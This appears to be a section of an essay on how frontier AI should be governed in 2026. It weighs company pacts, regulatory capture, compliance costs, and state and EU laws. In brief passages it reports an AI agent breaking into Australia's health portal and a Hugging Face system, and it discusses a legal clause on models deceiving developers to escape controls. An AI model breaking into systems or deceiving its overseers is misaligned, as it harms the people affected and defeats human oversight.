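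Companies find it harder to wait when competitors outside their agreement can go ahead. American utilities could not lose customers to a foreign utility that ran its reactors less carefully, and the biologists' pause worked because laboratories everywhere joined it. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such protection from Google and Moonshot. New companies prefer not to join even INPO, which has the support of a regulator and an insurer.

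## State regulation: the case for it and the objections to it

A government can force Google to obey a limit on the pace of AI development, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could not impose one on Google even if both wanted it. The case for state regulation rests mostly on such powers. Critics question how well officials would use them, and for whose benefit.

### What a law can do that a pact cannot

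A pact covers only the companies that sign it, while a US law could cover every developer that trains or sells models in the country. On the earlier estimates, a pause by the two leading developers would delay the frontier by about six weeks, and a pause by the five largest American developers would delay it by two to three months. A law that made all five pause could achieve the longer delay. But it couldn't stop Moonshot from training in China, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Delaying the frontier further would take tighter chip controls or a deal with China, and only governments can arrange either.

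A fine also changes the prisoner's dilemma more directly than the threat of future racing does. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier, a company gains 4 by racing while its rival holds back (10 instead of 6), and 3 by racing when its rival races too (3 instead of 0). Suppose the government catches a racing company with probability q and fines it F. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as

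q × F > 4.

If the government catches half of the violators, the fine F has to be more than 8. The companies don't have to trust each other or care much about the distant future, and adding more companies doesn't raise the threshold. But the fine has to be large compared with the gain from racing.

A regulator can also demand documents and punish companies for lying. When OpenAI reported that its agent had broken into Australia's health portal, it sent the report to a public mailbox. A legal duty to report would at least have set a deadline and specified where to send the report. Developers also don't need an antitrust waiver to pause if a statute orders them to.

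Another question is who has the right to decide. Altman recently said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. In the same poll, 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Because the question combined the two, some respondents may mainly have disliked data centres. The poll also does not show which rules people want. Austin concedes that few critics have clearly described a more democratic alternative.

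### What the companies asked for

Over five weeks in June and July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single American-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. But Amodei based his plan on the FAA, with a regulator that could block a release outright, while Hassabis based his on FINRA, with industry funding and reviews that would be voluntary at first. Altman wanted an international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would use access to models and markets as leverage.

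In the autumn, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the main policy statements of five companies more closely in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found less agreement. They thought the most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development at all.

| Company | Who would test or certify models | Could the government stop a release? | Outside audits |
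|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency | Yes, if the model risks catastrophic harm | Yes, perhaps with randomly assigned assessors |
| OpenAI | The Commerce Department's existing testing centre | Not addressed | Yes, under every state law |
| Google | A new industry-funded body under government supervision | No general power to block | Yearly, by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new licensing body | Yes, by refusing a licence | As part of licensing |
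| Meta | The government would see partly trained models | No | Not mentioned |

Only Anthropic and Microsoft clearly wanted the state to be able to stop a release, and Microsoft's plan was three years old. Google's proposal would let developers certify themselves before releasing a significantly more capable model, and auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own process. Audits of that sort accomplished little in the chemical industry. Meta warned that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month".

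OpenAI has made several proposals without saying who could overrule a developer. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that on 21 September the company called for international technical standards under US leadership. OpenAI's November proposal for capability limits did not say who would enforce them.

Anthropic's proposals became stricter. In June Amodei wanted mandatory outside tests for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and he wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. By 30 November he wanted it to be able to block training as well. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Michael Parekh calls this close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a run without showing any imminent danger. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and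 Allen, 2026) reports that the proposed law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

It was unclear in September whether Amodei wanted the approval process that Sacks accused him of wanting, but by December he plainly wanted something like it. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

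### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation ends up serving the companies it should restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries seek regulation because a government can keep out newcomers, hamper substitutes and hold up prices. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to two companies. Each company gains $500 million and will pay lobbyists to get it, while each customer loses $10 and probably never hears of the rule. Stigler found that American states in the 1930s tended to set tighter weight limits on lorries where lorries competed most directly with railways.

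Under this theory, a duopoly is close to the worst case, because two companies can organise more easily than twenty. The concentration that would help Anthropic and OpenAI keep a pact would also help them lobby.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules are so often justified by a good cause. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers gained from the bans because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had the money to reward them. In the AI dispute, the safety campaigners would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers, though Anthropic arguably belongs to both groups.

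Yandle's idea is more useful for predicting which version of a rule will pass than for judging whether the Baptists were right about drink. A standard example is the 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act, which in effect made new coal plants install scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a strict-looking rule, and the producers of high-sulphur coal kept their customers. So a sceptic should check which companies an AI bill covers, and whether a safe newcomer with little money could comply.

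Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei's November essay. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially if a company's product is a single family of models. He thought the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) compares Amodei to a maker of brand-name drugs that gets to design the approval process for generics. Anthropic's absence from July's letter supporting open-weight models adds to the suspicion. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that it was the only one of the biggest AI companies not to sign.

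*Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a column that The Alpena News printed under Erick Erickson's name, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new trunk carrier in 40 years. The board is a fair example of capture, but it controlled routes and fares. A different agency, the FAA, dealt with safety, and that is the one Amodei wants to copy. The FAA had trouble with Boeing because it depended on the company for information, but this didn't close the market to competitors. An AI regulator that didn't control prices or the number of competitors could do less for incumbents, though it could still help them by making its tests needlessly expensive.

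Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, attacked the leading developers on different grounds the day after Amodei's September essay. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* calls them a cartel and gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC recognised three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three (the SEC had recognised four more, but mergers absorbed them), and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their vehicles because these were complex and safety-critical.

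Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. But he wants guardrails and objects to who is writing them. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports his view that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of making AI safe. His objection applies to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI at least as much as to a statute. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, suspects the companies have changed tactics. In AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, Kak argues that they can no longer oppose every rule, so the next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

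### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose testing and auditing a model costs $5 million, whoever makes it. The large developer below has Anthropic's October run rate, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Developer | Revenue | Models a year | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Share of revenue | Cost if companies under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $81 billion | 4 | $20 million | 0.025% | $20 million |
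| Small | $100 million | 4 | $20 million | 20% | Nothing |
| Maker of custom models | $100 million | 200 | $1 billion | 1,000% | Nothing |

Sacks is right if there is no exemption, because the small developer bears a burden 810 times as heavy relative to its revenue, and the maker of custom models goes out of business. With the exemption, only the large developer bears any cost. The exemption creates a smaller problem, since a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million suddenly owes $20 million, about 4% of its revenue. Lawmakers could reduce this jump by phasing in the duties or by paying for the tests with a levy on revenue.

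For a company that wants to join the frontier, the cost of training matters far more than the cost of the tests. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter, and a newcomer with anything like that budget could also afford the tests.

### Do the rules Anthropic supports spare small companies?

Amodei answers the capture charge by saying that his proposals already exempt smaller companies. In an August post on X, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He said that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

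That is nearly right. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish at least a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the law's fines apply only to them. A start-up that trains only models below that compute threshold has no duties under the law, however many it trains, so almost all of Sacks's long tail of custom models would be exempt.

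The computing threshold may also spare some large companies. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure includes every stage of training, most of those models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. The legislature presumably didn't intend this result, which shows how quickly a threshold can go out of date when developers learn to build capable models with less computing.

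The companies' lobbying is another test of the capture theory, because companies should support rules that protect them. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) records that Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed New York's similar RAISE Act. Meta, OpenAI and Google all wanted federal law to override the states. If SB 53 protected the leading companies from competition, most of them did not act as though it did. Anthropic's record is more mixed than Amodei suggests, though. He lists RAISE among the laws the company helped to pass, but his co-founder Jack Clark had publicly criticised the bill, partly because of the risk to smaller companies.

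SB 53 is a light law, and the answer might be different for a law that required a licence to train. An agency that could stop training runs would have a valuable permission to grant or withhold, and the companies that dealt with it every week would know its staff best. The exemptions do much more to reduce the burden of fixed costs than to prevent the industry from capturing its regulator, which was Stigler's concern.

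### Incompetence and abuse

The US government intervened in frontier AI several times in 2026 without any law written for the purpose. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought the model was similarly capable. Nolan describes the administration as restricting and releasing models "with few rules or transparency". The harm spread beyond the two companies. Kahn notes that Britain began to study how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security.

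The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a stronger warning about abuse. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

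An administration that punishes a supplier over contract terms could also delay its licence application. Amodei, whose company was the target of such punishment, still wants the government to have the power to block models. He would limit the power to the four listed risks, base decisions on outside tests and add protections against political favouritism. By November, according to Parekh, he also wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

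The events of 2026 can support either side. They show that officials may use power over AI badly, but also that they already have such power, under laws with little guidance on how to judge a model. Refusing to pass an AI statute would leave that power in place. A statute with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal would probably make a repeat of June less likely, provided it replaced the existing discretion rather than adding to it. How well this would work depends on whether the courts enforce the limits, and in Anthropic's case they have ruled both ways.

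In a post that Kahn quotes, Sacks also predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China. Queues are a real risk. If an agency can test ten models a month and developers submit twelve, the backlog grows by two a month. After a year, a new model would wait about ten weeks, which would use up much of a typical lead over competitors. But the leading companies together release perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year, and an agency that tested only those could keep up if Congress paid for enough staff. As for China, Kahn points out that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones.

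### Slow laws and a changeable administration

Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the new interest in regulation was at least a year behind the technology. He described the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic's answer had been to ask for disclosure first and stricter rules once the risks were clear. This is sensible if the stricter rules come in time. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

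Europe's experience supports the complaint that regulation is slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and the Commission could not fine the models' developers until August 2026. The US Commerce Department, however, restricted Anthropic's models almost overnight. Governments can evidently act fast when they use broad discretion, but are slow to write the rules that would make their actions predictable.

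The administration's position has also been hard to predict, so a developer starting a long training run can't tell which rules will apply when the run ends. In late 2025 Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws. Amodei welcomed a later order as a modest step towards a greater role for government, and in August he supported reported plans to test frontier models before release. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, and two weeks later he signed the voluntary commitment with the companies. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

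Congress may now pass AI legislation. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. To become law, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could go further.

### The laws at the end of 2026

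California and the European Union have laws in force that apply to frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties for those presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10²⁵ operations |
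| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test for and reduce serious risks, secure the model, keep records for the AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

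An American fine of $1 million equals about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue at a run rate of $81 billion. The European maximum would be roughly $2.4 billion, or eleven days of revenue. In the prisoner's dilemma, the American fine is much too small to offset what a company could gain by racing, while the European one might offset the gain from a short lead.

California's law gives legal force to promises that used to have none. If a large developer's framework says that it will halt development at a "critical" level of risk, the state's attorney-general can sue the developer for continuing. But the company can amend the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law also requires developers to report critical incidents, but losing control of a model counts as one only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive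 their developer to escape its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under either provision.

The European law comes closest to what Amodei wants from Washington. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But a developer doesn't need permission to release a model, and it is less clear how far the law applies to models that a company uses only internally. None of these laws limits the pace of AI development.

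### Enforced self-regulation

Several designs combine the companies' knowledge with a public authority's power to punish. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes one called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes safety rules for its own operations, and an agency approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff do most of the monitoring and must report violations that managers refuse to correct. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, as though the legislature had written them.

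In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, the regulator first tries to persuade a company to comply. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up a "pyramid" of penalties, from warnings to fines and eventually to the loss of the company's licence. The threat of severe penalties is supposed to make the mild ones effective. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that companies might capture the regulator, so they proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, with a right to take part in negotiations and to sue.

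SB 53 is a partial version of this. California makes companies write rules and can fine them for breaking them, but no official has to approve the rules, and the largest penalty is $1 million. Requiring approval would address the vagueness that SaferAI's graders found in companies' frameworks. The design holds up well against the objections about speed and cost, because companies can update their own rules and small companies can write simple ones. It does less to address the objection about competence, since an agency that doesn't understand a model can't tell whether the company's rules are any good, a problem the FAA had with Boeing.

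### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, before Clark co-founded Anthropic, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private bodies to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these bodies. The bodies would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that let its clients miss the target. Amodei mentions regulatory markets as an alternative to a federal agency. Ball's plan, which gives certified developers protection from some lawsuits, is similar but optional.

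Private regulators could pay competitive salaries and revise their tests every month. Political abuse would also be harder because officials would judge the regulators, not each model. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as issuers of mortgage securities could shop around for ratings.

An experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues provides good evidence on how to prevent this. It covered 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants had always hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things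 together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether a model is safe. Still, the experiment supports Anthropic's idea of random assignment and counts against the White House commitment, under which each company picks its own auditor.

### Audits under public supervision

A more modest option is to leave auditing to private firms and have a public body oversee them. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect accounting firms, set their standards and punish bad audits. *Beyond Capture* recommends similar bodies for AI, with independence guaranteed by statute, transparent operations and funding that doesn't depend on the companies they govern.

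The accounting board is a useful model, but such a body can still be captured. In 2018 prosecutors charged former board employees and partners at KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, over leaks of the board's confidential plans for which audits to inspect. Some of the employees had taken jobs at KPMG or hoped to. Karpf has a similar worry about evaluators who would like to work at Anthropic. The board at least had written rules against the leaks, and prosecutors to enforce them.

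For AI, the board would decide who counts as independent, so neither Anthropic nor its critics would have to accept the other's choice. It could publish its entry criteria, which would answer Gomez's complaint about the rating agencies. It could not stop a dangerous model unless Congress gave someone that power.

| Design | Objections it answers best | Main weakness | Who might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
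| Enforced self-regulation | Slowness, cost to small companies | The agency has to understand the company's rules | OpenAI, and critics of voluntary promises if the penalties are large |
| Licensed private regulators | Slowness, political abuse, lack of expertise | Competition in leniency | Anthropic, Ball and perhaps Google |
| Supervised audits | Doubts about who is independent, closed entry | No power to stop a model | Sacks, Anthropic and perhaps Gomez |

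The last column is partly guesswork, but supervised audits look like the easiest measure to agree on. Sacks has said he could accept them from independent auditors, and Amodei has wanted them required by law since June. It would be harder to agree on what happens when an auditor finds that a model is too dangerous. Amodei would let an agency stop it, while Sacks would leave the decision to the company, which would know that the auditor's report could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit.
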